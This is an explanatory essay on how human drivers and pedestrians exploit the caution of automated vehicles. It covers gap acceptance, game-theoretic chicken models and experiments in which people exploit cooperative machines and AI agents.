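# How assertive automated vehicles should be when human drivers exploit their caution

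## Caution, assertiveness and exploitation in traffic

An automated vehicle (AV) has software that does all the driving, at least under the conditions it was designed for. The driving policy is the part of that software that uses sensor data to choose the vehicle's next move. Developers have tended to make this policy cautious, so the AV keeps long distances, follows traffic rules and brakes when somebody enters its path. This caution protects people inside and outside the vehicle, but other drivers can learn to count on it. A driver who is sure that an AV will give way has less reason to yield.

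Suppose roadworks close one of two lanes, and the posted rule is to merge in turn, one car from each lane. Traffic in the open lane moves at 10 metres per second (36 km/h). An AV reaches the end of the closed lane, signals, and lets the car beside it pass. The next driver should leave a gap for the AV, but notices the sensors on its roof, expects it to wait, and closes up to the car in front. The AV waits. The following driver sees it wait and does the same. Half a dozen cars later, the AV is stopped at the cones with a queue behind it.

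Nobody has crashed or nearly crashed, but the AV's passengers and the people queuing behind them have lost some time, and each driver in the open lane has gained one place. AVs show similar caution in recorded traffic. Studies of junctions often count two road users as in conflict if the second reaches the shared point within a few seconds of the first. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) widened that window from 5 seconds to 10 because AVs that merged after a human driver often took longer than 5 seconds to follow.

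### Measuring the space between vehicles

A gap is the space from the rear of one vehicle to the front of the next. Engineers state it in metres or seconds. At 10 metres per second, a 30-metre gap is 3 seconds long. Time headway is the time between the fronts of two successive vehicles passing the same point, so it includes the length of the leading vehicle. If that vehicle is 5 metres long, a 30-metre gap at the same speed gives a headway of 3.5 seconds.

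The critical gap is the smallest gap that a driver will accept. A driver who refuses a gap of 2.4 seconds but accepts one of 3 seconds has a critical gap between the two. Bham (2008), in *Analyzing Microscopic Behavior*, applied this reasoning to 686 lane changes by drivers entering or leaving a Californian freeway, and estimated the gaps they wanted ahead and behind separately. These averaged 1.17 seconds ahead and 1.26 seconds behind. Bham attributes the difference to drivers finding the rear gap harder to judge, since they see it in a mirror or over a shoulder.

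In the merging scene, these averages are 11.7 metres ahead and 12.6 metres behind. Adding 5 metres for the car itself, an average human driver needs a gap of a little over 29 metres. A 30-metre gap is therefore barely enough, and a driver in the open lane can make it too small by moving up a metre or two. This takes only slight acceleration, which an onlooker might not notice.

Critical gaps are harder to establish than these figures suggest. *Modeling gap acceptance behavior allowing for perceptual distortions and exogenous influences* (2025) points out that the critical gap can't be measured directly because it exists only in the driver's mind. It also changes with waiting time, rain, the driver's age and the type of vehicle approaching. TU Delft's textbook chapter *Gap acceptance theory and models* criticises the 1985 edition of the American *Highway Capacity Manual* for equating the critical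 gap with the median headway that drivers accept. Drivers accept many gaps far longer than they need, so that median can be too high. Bham found 290 further lane changes in which the driver took a shorter gap than any available in the preceding five seconds, perhaps because the driver had not yet reached the intended spot. Drivers may therefore refuse gaps they consider safe, and accept short ones without being hostile.

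A cut-in is a lane change that ends close in front of another vehicle. Suppose the AV has merged and follows the car ahead at 20 metres, or 2 seconds. A 5-metre car moves into that space, leaving 8 metres, or 0.8 seconds, in front of the AV. To restore its 2-second gap, the AV must drop back 12 metres, which again leaves a 20-metre space for another driver to move into.

Time to collision is the gap divided by the closing speed, which is the speed at which the gap is shrinking. Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Lane Departure Collisions*, a test protocol from the European car-safety programme, defines it as the time left before impact if both parties keep their present speeds. If the AV enters the open lane at 8 metres per second, 12 metres ahead of a car doing 10, the closing speed is 2 metres per second and the time to collision is 6 seconds. If the driver behind speeds up to 12 metres per second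 to shut the AV out, the time to collision falls to 3 seconds. Two cars travelling at the same speed have no time to collision, even if they are only 3 metres apart, because the gap is not shrinking. Researchers therefore usually report time to collision alongside the gap.

### Right of way and negotiation

In the merging scene, the sign settles who should go first, but the AV still does not get in. Drivers obey a red light more reliably than a sign, and *Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving* (2022) uses that contrast to mark where interaction begins. Following a definition by Markkula and colleagues, the review treats road users as interacting when their behaviour appears to be influenced by the possibility that both intend to occupy the same space at the same time. Two drivers on different arms of a junction with traffic lights usually do not influence each other in this way, but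 two drivers at the end of a closed lane do, and they settle who goes first mostly by slowing, creeping forward or closing gaps.

*A taxonomy of strategic human interactions in traffic conflicts* (Sarkar, Larson and Czarnecki, 2021) sorts these movements by what a road user first does about the right of way and whether that road user then responds to the other. Someone with the right of way may relinquish it by waiting, as the AV at the cones repeatedly does, or adhere to it by setting off. In assertive adherence, the driver sets off with unusually sharp acceleration to discourage anyone from taking their place. Someone without the right of way who goes anyway commits a violation, or an aggressive violation if the start is sharp. Each kind can be responsive, where the driver adjusts if the other does not back down, or unresponsive, where the driver carries on.

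Here, deference means giving way to another road user, even when one has the right of way. Assertiveness means taking or holding a place one has a fair claim to, while accepting that others must adjust. Aggression means taking a place without a fair claim to it, by forcing others to avoid a collision.

The line between assertive and aggressive driving is clearest in awkward cases. If the AV edges towards the open lane on its turn and the driver behind has to ease off the accelerator, that driver may be annoyed, but the move is assertive because the place was the AV's and the adjustment is small. If the AV drifts over when it is not its turn and the driver behind must brake hard, the move is aggressive, however slow and smooth it is. Sarkar and colleagues would consider acceleration before calling a move aggressive, whereas the definition used here depends on whether the AV has a claim to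 the place and on what others are forced to do.

A harder case is a vehicle that has the right of way and keeps going when the other driver can no longer stop. Priority entitles a vehicle to go first, but it is difficult to see how it could entitle it to cause a collision, so this too counts as aggression. Giving way is also not always timid, since an AV that lets a long lorry in before the lorry's turn may clear the queue sooner for everybody.

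### Exploitation and recalibration

Exploitation means that a driver in the open lane takes an advantage from an AV that they would not take from a human driver, because they expect the AV to give way. A driver who pushes into every queue, regardless of who is driving the other car, is not exploiting the AV in this sense. Recalibration means that a driver accepts smaller margins near an AV because they judge that it brakes more reliably, with no intent to take advantage.

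A driver might change lanes 8 metres ahead of an AV but leave a human driver 12, because she thinks software does not get distracted. If the lane was free for her to enter and she only reduced the margin, she has recalibrated. If she takes the AV's turn at a merge with the same 8 metres because she knows it will let her, she has exploited it. A camera could record identical gaps and speeds in both cases. The difference is in how she would treat an AV that had equally good brakes but held its turn as firmly as most people do. She would still change lanes at 8 metres if she had only recalibrated, but she would wait if she had been exploiting the AV's caution.

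In practice, drivers have mixed motives. Paschalidis and Chen (2022), in *Moral disengagement mechanisms in interactions of human drivers with autonomous vehicles*, describe a simulator study by TRL, a British transport laboratory, in which some participants felt able to take shorter gaps in front of AVs because they assumed that an AV would react faster and that its makers had programmed it to avoid crashes. The first assumption suggests recalibration, while the second is consistent with either recalibration or exploitation. A few people in field trials have also "tested" an AV, apparently just to see what it would do.

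The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A more assertive AV gives drivers less reason to exploit it, but does little about a driver who trusts it to brake in time. Recalibration can also cause harm, because the AV may stop in time when the human driver behind it does not.

### How the worry arose

In 2016, Volvo and Mercedes-Benz both raised this problem publicly. According to Paschalidis and Chen, Volvo planned to leave its first AVs unmarked so that other drivers would not compete with them, and the head of Mercedes-Benz USA warned that people would bully AVs unless engineers made them more aggressive.

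The best-known evidence came in December 2016 from the London School of Economics and the tyre maker Goodyear, which paid for the research. Tennant, Howard and colleagues (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, combined six focus groups totalling 48 people with an online survey of about 12,000 drivers in 11 European countries. One British focus-group member said of AVs, "you're going to mug them right off", meaning that drivers would take advantage of them, because the AVs would stop and drivers could go round them. GeekWire correctly attributed the line to a single participant. TechRadar's *Road rage drivers will bully self-driving cars, suggests study* attributed it to "the more aggressive drivers questioned in the survey", which makes one person's remark look like a finding about thousands of drivers.

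The survey results themselves were milder. For *Public discomfort at the prospect of autonomous vehicles*, Tennant, Stares and Howard (2019) showed drivers a diagram of a lorry blocking one lane. Asked to imagine an AV stuck behind the lorry while they were in the free lane, a clear majority said they would treat it like any other car. Only a small minority would not help it. With the positions reversed, few thought an oncoming AV would make it easier to get round the lorry. Less sociable drivers, who described their driving as more combative than considerate, were more likely to refuse help and to expect an easier time getting past.

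In the 2016 summary, a quarter of respondents admitted that they at least sometimes force their way into a merging queue. Of these, 64% were in the more AV-friendly half of the sample, compared with the roughly 50% expected if this behaviour were unrelated to openness to AVs. The association with openness is moderate. Tennant and colleagues suggested only that such drivers "perhaps" see AVs as easier to deal with than people.

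In *Ready to bully automated vehicles on public roads?*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2020) surveyed 998 drivers in China and South Korea about their intentions in 11 traffic situations. Some participants read that the other car had a human driver, others that it was an AV. All rated from 1 to 10 how likely they were to do something improper, such as overtaking a slow car on the wrong side. Ratings were higher for AVs, though low overall. General attitudes toward AVs barely predicted the ratings (a correlation of −0.09), so hostility to the technology is a poor explanation for them.

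Another possible explanation for why drivers exploit automated vehicles is that the same act seems less wrong when the victim is a machine. Liu, Zhai and Li (2022) tested this in *Is it OK to bully automated cars?* by showing 956 people a video of a car braking abruptly in front of another. Viewers judged the braking less harshly when the car behind was described as automated, but only if the questions reminded them who the victim was.

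In a talk reviewing this work, *Social interactions between human and machine drivers*, Liu (2022) described a study of nine everyday situations, such as whether to follow the car ahead closely. In this study, however, drivers' intentions to be polite or impolite were much the same towards AVs and ordinary cars. Liu thought that people might treat an AV as a normal car so long as it drives normally, or that the word "automated" might not have registered with them.

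### What stated intentions can support

These answers are weak evidence of what drivers do. Most respondents in 2016 had never encountered an AV, and Tennant and colleagues note that people adapt quickly to new technology in ways they do not foresee. The share of respondents uncomfortable with driving alongside AVs fell from 41% to 32% during the questionnaire itself, which took about 20 minutes. Drivers also gave less obliging answers about being in the free lane if they had first imagined being stuck behind the lorry, including in versions with no AV.

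Survey respondents also take no risk when they give a rating. On the road, a driver has a second or two to recognise the AV, find an opening and accept some chance of misjudging it. Some respondents will exaggerate what they do and others will hide it, and nobody knows which error is larger. A higher score on a ten-point scale also doesn't measure how often the behaviour occurs. The scales cover more than exploitation, since they include overtaking a slow AV on the wrong side, which doesn't take a place the AV had a claim to.

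Still, the surveys show that the idea of exploiting automated vehicles' caution occurs to people without much prompting and appeals more to some drivers than to others. Finding out whether they act on it requires observing them, as researchers have since done in experiments and in traffic recordings such as those used in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026). The merge can be modelled as a game of chicken, in which each side prefers to go while the other yields, and the worst outcome for both is that neither yields.

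The case of the AV at the cones raises three questions. Do drivers exploit AVs, and how much? How do designers set the balance between giving way and insisting? Who gets to set that balance, when a firmer AV would put some of the risk on people in other cars who never chose to ride in an AV?

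## Why a car that always yields loses its turn

Chicken is named after a dare in which two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses. At the roadworks, the players are the AV and the driver in the open lane, and the winner gets the next place in the queue.

Suppose an unobstructed trip is worth 10 to either side, giving way subtracts 2, and a collision is worth −100. In each cell below, the driver's payoff comes first and the AV's second.

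| | AV gives way | AV goes |
|---|---|---|
| Driver gives way | 8, 8 | 8, 10 |
| Driver goes | 10, 8 | −100, −100 |

In a Nash equilibrium, neither side would gain by changing only its own choice. This table has two equilibria in which neither side chooses at random: the driver goes and the AV gives way, or the AV goes and the driver gives way. The payoffs favour neither, although the merge-in-turn sign favours one or the other depending on whose turn it is. A pattern in which drivers always go and AVs always wait is therefore as stable as one in which they take turns.

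In the third equilibrium, each side chooses at random. Suppose the driver thinks the AV will go with probability q. The driver's expected payoff from going is then 10(1 − q) − 100q, or 10 − 110q, and the payoff from giving way is 8 whatever the AV does. Going is therefore better only if q is below 2/110, or about 1.8%. If each side goes with exactly that probability, neither can gain by changing.

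This third equilibrium would be a very bad way to run traffic. Both sides would go about once in 3,025 encounters, and both would wait in 96% of them. Each side would average 8, the same as it would get by always giving way. But the equilibrium does give a useful threshold of 1.8%. A driver who thinks q is higher than that waits, and one who thinks it is lower goes. If q is zero, a driver gets 10 by going and 8 by waiting, so every driver who cares only about these payoffs takes the AV's turn.

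The threshold is what a person loses by giving way, divided by what they lose, compared with an unobstructed trip, if both sides go. People with more to lose from a collision therefore need less deterrence. If a pedestrian values a collision at −10,000, the threshold falls from 1.8% to 0.02%, or one chance in 5,000.

### Threatening a delay instead of a crash

Nobody would license an AV that deliberately drove into 2% of the cars that cut it off. Suppose instead that the AV always stops short of a collision. If both sides go, they brake hard, stop and have to work out who goes first, which lowers each side's payoff by 8. Each then gets 2 instead of −100. The driver's expected payoff from going becomes 10 − 8q, and the threshold rises to 2/8, or 25%.

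A mild penalty deters drivers only if it is frequent. An AV that holds its place in one merge out of ten deters drivers if they expect a crash, but not if they expect a delay. The delay must also be worse for the driver than giving way. As the difference between the two shrinks, the share of merges in which the AV must hold its place rises towards 100%. If the delay is less bad than giving way, even an AV that always holds its place deters nobody.

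The AV and its passengers also lose out in these standoffs. If a share s of drivers push in, an AV that always holds its place gets an average payoff of 10 − 8s, against 8 for one that always yields. Holding is worthwhile only while fewer than a quarter of drivers push in. An AV that must never threaten a crash therefore has to leave drivers who push in clearly worse off than those who wait, without creating danger, and often enough that drivers expect it.

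### When the cars steer themselves apart

Collision avoidance can also remove the reason to give way when both cars have it. Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023), in *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, analysed two cars that meet head-on on a single-lane road. A driver gains b from an unobstructed trip and loses c by swerving by hand. If both cars go straight, automatic steering moves them apart at the last moment, and each driver loses c*. A driver who goes straight ends up with b or b − c*, depending on what the other driver does, while a driver who swerves ends up with b − c. If c* is no greater than c, going straight is always at least as good as swerving.

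With b at 10, c at 2 and c* at 1.5, a driver who goes straight earns 10 if the other gives way and 8.5 if both go straight. A driver who gives way earns 8. Over two rounds, two drivers who always go straight earn 17 each, while two who take turns giving way earn 18 each. But in any single round, a driver earns less by giving way than by going straight.

Shirado and colleagues tested this with 300 people, who drove small robot cars over the internet in pairs for ten rounds. Without assistance, exactly one of the two drivers gave way in 34.6% of rounds. With automatic steering, this fell to 4.7%, and there were fewer crashes. When the cars also braked automatically before steering apart, driving straight at each other took more time than swerving by hand, and the drop in yielding disappeared. This supports the payoff argument, since steering prevented head-on crashes in both versions and the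 time lost by not yielding made the difference. Both drivers were people with the same equipment, so we can't infer from the result how often drivers would take an AV's turn.

A driver facing an AV that always yields is better off than these players, because the driver can leave it entirely to the AV to avoid the collision.

### Commitment

Commitment, which the economist Thomas Schelling made central to the study of conflict, means being bound to a course of action in a way the other side knows about. According to the announcement of his Nobel Prize, he showed that a party can strengthen its position by openly worsening its own options. In a game of chicken, for example, a driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver must swerve to avoid a crash.

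Drivers use a milder version at busy junctions. *Arusha Perpetual Chicken*, an essay about traffic in the Tanzanian city of Arusha, describes drivers who win their turn by being the first to reach a speed at which they obviously can't stop. The drivers are then no longer choosing at the same time, because one has already committed and the other can only respond.

An AV known to yield every time has in effect committed to letting other drivers go first. Holding out for longer doesn't help if they know when it will give up. In an example from INFORMS (2011), an American society for operations research, two cars drive towards each other, and one driver is known to flinch two seconds before impact. The other driver wins by planning to flinch at 1.9 seconds. Drivers can beat an AV in the same way if it creeps forward at a merge but always stops at the same distance.

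Schelling also argued that uncertain retaliation is more credible than certain retaliation. Few people would believe that a driver will definitely crash rather than lose one place in a queue, because the driver would suffer too. But they may well believe there is a 2% chance that the driver hasn't seen them or is in a foul mood, and in the payoff table that chance is enough to deter them.

### One policy in every car

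Human drivers create this uncertainty without trying. If 2 drivers in 100 never give way and the other 98 always do, a driver who meets one of them at a merge can't tell which kind it is. That driver faces a q of 2%, just over the threshold, and waits, so the 98 who would have yielded keep their turns. If AVs are recognisable and all follow the same always-yield policy, other drivers know that any AV they meet will give way and have no reason to wait for it.

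A fleet's policy is also easier for other drivers to learn than one person's habits. A car that insisted in 1.8% of merges would still have about a 5% chance of giving way 164 times in a row, so it takes well over a hundred encounters to tell it from a car that never insists. Nobody meets the same stranger that often, but in a city with thousands of identical AVs a commuter might have that many encounters with them within months, and can also learn from other people's experience. With the milder penalty, where the threshold is 25%, about ten encounters are enough. *Empirical game theory of pedestrian interaction for autonomous vehicles* (Camara, Romano and colleagues, 2018) mentions a driverless minibus that ran for several weeks in La Rochelle, France, and Trikala, Greece. Once local people had learned that it stopped for any obstacle, pedestrians and drivers regularly pushed in front of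 it, some pedestrians just for fun.

A fleet with one policy also has more reason to insist on its turn than any single driver has. With the delay payoffs, an AV that holds its place against someone who pushes in loses 6, because it gets 2 instead of 8. If that person then waits for the next three AVs from the same fleet, the fleet gains 2 each time and breaks even. A human driver who held their place would also lose 6, but most of the later gains would go to other drivers. The operator can also change every car's policy in one software update, which makes what drivers have learned out of date.

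### Millard-Ball's pedestrians

The best-known version of the argument concerns pedestrians. Adam Millard-Ball makes it in *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), a summary of his article published online that year and in print in 2018. He argues that on most streets today, pedestrians let cars go first even where pedestrians have the right of way, because they would be hurt far worse in a collision and the driver might be drunk or distracted. An AV is never drunk or distracted and obeys the law, so pedestrians can cross whenever they like, as long as it can see them and has room to brake.

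Millard-Ball notes that a good way to win the game of chicken is to be a sociopath who would rather die than swerve, which an AV can't be. Pedestrians gain by being unpredictable, since just stepping off the kerb makes the car slow down. The Register's *Self-driving cars doomed to be bullied by pedestrians* (2016) quotes his article, which compares the situation to "a street filled with unaccompanied five-year-old children". He expects AVs to be slow in dense city centres and some trips to shift to walking and cycling. He also suggests that AVs might cut in front of one another, since each can rely on the other to brake.

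The conclusion assumes that AVs are common and follow the law strictly, that pedestrians trust them to stop, and that the authorities let people cross at will. Pedestrians must also be able to recognise an AV, which Millard-Ball says will be difficult while AVs share the road with human drivers (Yvkoff, 2016, *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell*). Local custom also matters. Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* describes his view that social norms now decide who gives way at crossings. If pedestrians usually wait, drivers don't expect anyone to step out, and crossing becomes more dangerous. Millard-Ball expects AVs to make such customs irrelevant, but people may keep following them for some time after the danger has gone.

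Millard-Ball calls the argument a thought experiment. In *Driving change*, a profile by his university, UC Santa Cruz, he said that he wanted to step in front of an AV but always saw them a bit too late.

### The sequential chicken model

The payoff table gives each side a single decision, but road users approaching each other adjust their speed many times. *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Fox, Camara and Markkula, 2018) models this as a series of small games between an AV and a pedestrian or another vehicle, where no sign determines who goes first. The two players move along lines of squares towards the point where their paths cross. On each turn, both simultaneously choose to move one square or two. A player who slows down loses time, and if the two arrive together, both receive the collision penalty.

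Let v(y, x) be the value of the game to each player when they are y and x squares from the crossing point. Each turn is then a game of chicken whose payoffs are the values of the positions that the players' moves lead to.

| | Second player moves 1 | Second player moves 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First player moves 1 | v(y−1, x−1) | v(y−1, x−2) |
| First player moves 2 | v(y−2, x−1) | v(y−2, x−2) |

The final positions have known values, so a computer can work backwards from them. Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, count a collision when both players are on the crossing point or one square short of it. Suppose each is three squares away. If both move two squares, they collide. If both move one, any next move puts them both in the collision area. They avoid each other only if one hurries and the other slows. With equal payoffs and no way to signal, neither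 can do much better than toss a coin, so they collide about half the time.

Players seldom get that close, because on each earlier turn one of them may slow while the other doesn't. That settles who goes first, and both then move at full speed. The overall chance of a collision can be very small, but Fox and colleagues found that it can't be zero under optimal play when position is the only signal. An AV that accepted no chance of a collision would be back at q = 0.

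This result assumes that both players value time and collisions equally, and that each knows this. It also assumes that they can't steer aside or stop, and that they signal only by their positions. Two polite road users would collide if they could only slow down, but real ones can stop, so they usually end up in a standoff, which is the delay game with its 25% threshold. Fox and colleagues take the result as a reason to add other signals, and Camara and colleagues suggest replacing the collision with a smaller penalty, such as a horn blast or a jet of water.

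Camara and Fox (2022), in *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust*, also report that when a collision would be worse for one side, that side gives way more often. This is realistic for a pedestrian facing a car, but it means that the people who can be hurt most do most of the yielding.

In tests, the model has matched people's movements better than their real priorities. Camara, Cosar and colleagues, in *Towards pedestrian-AV interaction*, had 18 people play the game in pairs by walking on a floor grid. About 11% of their moves departed from optimal play, but the model's best fit implied that they minded a collision no more than losing two-thirds of a turn.

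Soni and Fox then used a real AV, limited to 0.2 metres per second, and 27 pedestrians who each crossed its path 20 times. The closer pedestrians got, the more likely they were to have given way, much as the model predicts. The best-fitting collision penalty was only 3 seconds of lost time, whereas they would expect millions of seconds in real traffic. Soni and Fox suggest that people were avoiding the discomfort of a near miss, or trusted the safety operator on board to stop the vehicle. The operator made three emergency stops, and the pedestrians involved said they had been deliberately testing the operator and would have been less aggressive had there not been one. Although there were only three such incidents, they match what the payoff table predicts when someone else guarantees that there will be no crash.

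The match between model and behaviour is only moderate evidence for the model. Many other theories would probably also predict that people yield more as they get closer, and Soni and Fox accept that another model might fit better. Within the last metre, nearly everyone gave way, whereas sequential chicken predicts that about half would.

### What drivers believe and want

Drivers act on their own estimate of q, which may be wrong. *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving*, a 2025 survey, describes a model that gives disproportionate weight to a small chance of a severe collision. In simulation, its choices matched those of human drivers more closely than a standard game did. People who weigh risk this way may wait for an AV that would have yielded. Drivers also need to trust that the AV's brakes and sensors will work, not only that it is designed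 to yield. If a collision is worth −10,000, a one-in-a-thousand chance that the AV fails to stop is five times the threshold. Drivers can reduce that risk by cutting in only where the AV has plenty of room, so exploitation should be most common at low speeds and with wide gaps.

Courtesy changes the payoffs. If guilt about taking the AV's turn lowers a driver's payoff from going by 3, to 7, the driver will wait, which is worth 8, even if q is zero. The AV at the cones needs only one such driver. An average of one car passes before somebody lets the AV in if half the drivers are courteous, and four if one in five is. The half dozen that went by in the merging scene would be typical if about one driver in seven were courteous. A crowded crossing is harder for the AV, because everyone has to hold back at once. If ten people reach the kerb and each has an 80% chance of waiting, all ten wait only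 about 11% of the time. Millard-Ball's gridlock is therefore more plausible in a busy city centre than at a merge.

Fines work in the same way. If a fine hurts as much as losing 100 and drivers expect one for 3% of the turns they take, they expect to lose 3 per turn, which is more than the 2 they gain. Liability for crashes also matters, though partly for a different reason. *Liability Design for Autonomous Vehicles and Human-Driven Vehicles* (2019) used a game between drivers, an AV manufacturer and lawmakers to show that drivers may take less care when they believe the roads have become safer, and that well-chosen liability rules improve the outcome. Taking less care for that reason is closer to recalibration than to exploitation.

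Finally, few drivers know an AV's policy, and some won't notice that it is an AV. *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (2025) cites field experiments in which drivers following an AV changed their behavior only when they could see that it was one. Suppose AVs are unmarked and always yield, while human drivers insist 5% of the time. A driver who can't tell them apart faces a q of 5% multiplied by the human share of traffic. This stays above 1.8% until AVs make up about 64% of the cars on the road, so on these numbers Volvo's plan to leave its first AVs unmarked would have worked only until then.

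## Do people exploit cooperative machines in experimental games?

In the payoff table, a driver takes the AV's turn because she is sure it will yield. If she cared only about time, she would do the same to a human driver she was equally sure would yield. But most people also care about fairness, at least towards other people. Economists measure how much by letting participants take real money from a partner who has trusted them. If people take more from a machine than from a human who behaves the same way, predictability can't be the only reason they exploit the machine.

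In *Algorithm exploitation* (2021), Karpus, Krüger and colleagues ran nine experiments of this kind with almost 2,000 online workers in the United States. Each person played one game, once, after learning whether their partner was a human or an AI. In the main experiments, the AI cooperated as often as human players had in the same role. Participants read that its makers were developing it to reason much like people do.

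The clearest result comes from the Trust game. The first player can stop, which leaves both players with 30 points, or hand the decision to the second player. The second player then either shares, for 70 points each, or takes 100 and leaves the first player nothing. Each point was worth 2 cents, so taking everything instead of sharing gained the second player 60 cents and cost the first $1.40.

The second players chose after the other side had already given way, so they were in much the same position as a driver who has just watched the AV stop at the cones. Of these players, 75% shared with a human and 34% shared with an AI. The other 66% took everything from the AI, but 25% took everything when playing with a human, so exploitation in the sense used here accounts for about 41 of those 66 percentage points.

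In both the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, the players choose at the same moment. Two cooperators get 70 points each, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 100. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that cooperator gets nothing, and two defectors get 30 each. In Chicken, the cooperator gets 20, and two defectors get nothing.

| Game and role | Cooperated with a human | Cooperated with an AI | Expected a human to cooperate | Expected an AI to cooperate |
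|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, first player | 74% | 78% | 56% | 55% |
| Trust, second player | 75% | 34% | 79% | 83% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 49% | 36% | 59% | 52% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% | 67% | 70% |
| Stag Hunt | 86% | 80% | 78% | 79% |

The evidence for the 13-point gaps in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken is weaker than the evidence for the gap in Trust. Karpus and colleagues had predicted lower cooperation with the AI and tested only for that. If they had tested for a difference in either direction, both results would have fallen just short of the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

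### Distrust and rivalry

Participants expected about as much cooperation from an AI as from a human, so distrust doesn't seem to explain why they cooperated less with an AI. Second players in the Trust game didn't need to guess, since they already knew what the first player had done. In Chicken, distrust should make people more cooperative, because anyone who expects the other player to go does better by yielding. Among Chicken players who expected their partner to cooperate, 73% cooperated with a human and 57% with an AI.

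Some people may also exploit a machine out of rivalry, because they want to beat it. Karpus and colleagues tested this with the Stag Hunt, in which two cooperators get 100 points each, a defector always gets 50, and a player who cooperates alone gets nothing. Someone who expects their partner to cooperate but defects anyway gives up 50 points to finish 50 ahead.

Few people did this with either a human or an AI. Among those who expected cooperation, 98% cooperated with a human and 91% with an AI. Karpus and colleagues attribute the difference to participants being less confident in their predictions about the AI. Even if rivalry explained the whole 7-point difference, it would still be well below the 16- or 17-point gap among the equivalent players in Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma. People showed less restraint towards the AI mostly when they could profit from doing so. When cooperation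 was in their own interest, as it was for first players in Trust who expected their partner to share, they relied on the AI as readily as on a human.

The first player in the Trust game may cooperate out of self-interest, so a second player who takes everything isn't necessarily taking advantage of kindness. Karpus and colleagues therefore designed a game called Reciprocity, in which the first player takes a risk for the second with nothing extra to gain. The second player then chooses between $1 each and $2 for themselves alone. Of those who reached this choice, 43% shared with a human and 22% with an AI.

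Karpus and colleagues also repeated Trust and Chicken with different descriptions of the AI. They told half of the participants that it earned money for an institution, and told the rest nothing about how it reasoned. The Trust result was replicated. In Chicken, more people cooperated than before, which the researchers attributed partly to weaker exploitation and partly to greater caution during the COVID-19 pandemic. This makes the result for Chicken, the game most like a contested merge, one of the less secure.

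### The comparison with Japan

In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) had 600 people in Japan play the Trust game or the Prisoner's Dilemma, and compared the results with those of the earlier American experiments. The instructions were translated and the stakes were similar. In Japan, 66% of second players in the Trust game shared with a human and 56% with an AI. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation was almost the same with both, at 41% and 42%.

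The researchers describe exploitation as absent in Japan, but these data can't establish that. The 10-point gap in the Trust game was not statistically significant (p = 0.109), so it could plausibly be due to chance, but it could also reflect a real difference. Karpus and colleagues calculated that, with both games combined, they had only a 23% chance of detecting a real effect of the size they observed.

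Showing that the countries differ also requires an interaction test, which compares the two gaps directly. A gap that is significant in only one country is not enough. In the American Trust game, about three second players shared with a human for each one who didn't, so the odds of sharing were roughly 3 to 1. With an AI, the odds were about 1 to 2. The odds with an AI were therefore 0.17 times the odds with a human, compared with 0.65 times in Japan.

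The Japanese ratio is 3.9 times the American one, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 10.6 (p = 0.006). This is good evidence that second players in the Japanese sample exploited the AI less than those in the American sample, though they may still have exploited it somewhat. The same test showed no significant difference between the countries in the Prisoner's Dilemma (p = 0.334), so the evidence for a difference comes largely from the Trust game.

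"Culture" here means only country of residence. The result may not extend to Japan's neighbours. In the survey by Liu, Du and colleagues, drivers in China and South Korea said they would be somewhat more likely to treat an AV improperly than a human driver.

### Guilt

Karpus and colleagues suggest that people exploit machines more because they feel less guilty about it. After each game, participants rated their guilt from 0 to 6. Americans who had exploited a cooperative partner averaged 1.5 if the partner was human and 0.7 if it was an AI. Japanese participants averaged 2.5 after exploiting an AI and about the same after exploiting a human.

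This pattern fits the explanation, but it doesn't show that guilt caused the difference in behaviour. People gave the ratings after they had acted, and the comparison covers only those who had exploited their partner, so it leaves out anyone who held back out of guilt. The difference between the countries' guilt gaps also became statistically insignificant once the researchers adjusted for age, gender and other characteristics (p rose from 0.031 to 0.072).

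Differences in guilt between the two countries don't predict differences in behaviour either. Japanese participants felt worse about exploiting an AI than Americans did about exploiting a human, yet in the Trust game they shared with the AI less often than Americans shared with humans. Guilt matches behaviour only when human and machine partners are compared within each country. LMU Munich's press release *Philosophy* (2025) presents guilt as the researchers' explanation but omits the paper's warning that the evidence is correlational.

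Karpus also offers a different explanation in a 2023 interview with Amsterdam Drone Week, *Can man and machine work together?* He describes cooperation between people as a compromise in which each side could be nasty but chooses not to be. He says people know that machines are programmed to be nice, so they think it's safe to take advantage of them. If the cause is a lack of guilt, reminding drivers of the passengers inside an AV might help. If his second explanation is right, an AV that sometimes refuses to give way might get more cooperation.

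### Partners that talk and sometimes refuse

An experiment with AI agents offers some support for the second idea. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026), 1,152 people played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. They met a new partner in each round and exchanged messages before choosing whether to cooperate. The researchers gave each AI partner, which used a large language model, a cooperative, selfish or fair character. The fair agents gave slightly more weight to their own interest than to the joint interest, and occasionally broke a promise to cooperate.

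People cooperated less with the agents that always cooperated than they did with other humans. They cooperated about as much with the fair agents as with humans, even though they knew these were machines too.

The threat of a bad outcome, which makes players yield in the game of chicken, can't explain this. In the Prisoner's Dilemma a player earns more by defecting whatever the partner does, and nobody met the same partner twice. Social norms are a likelier explanation. The best predictor of cooperation was how much a participant thought other participants cooperated, and those estimates were highest among people paired with fair agents. Among people paired with always-cooperative agents, some thought others would return the agents' cooperation and some thought others would exploit it.

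The fair agents also talked differently and reached more agreements with their partners, so occasional refusals may not have caused the difference. An AV has no chance to hold a conversation at a merge.

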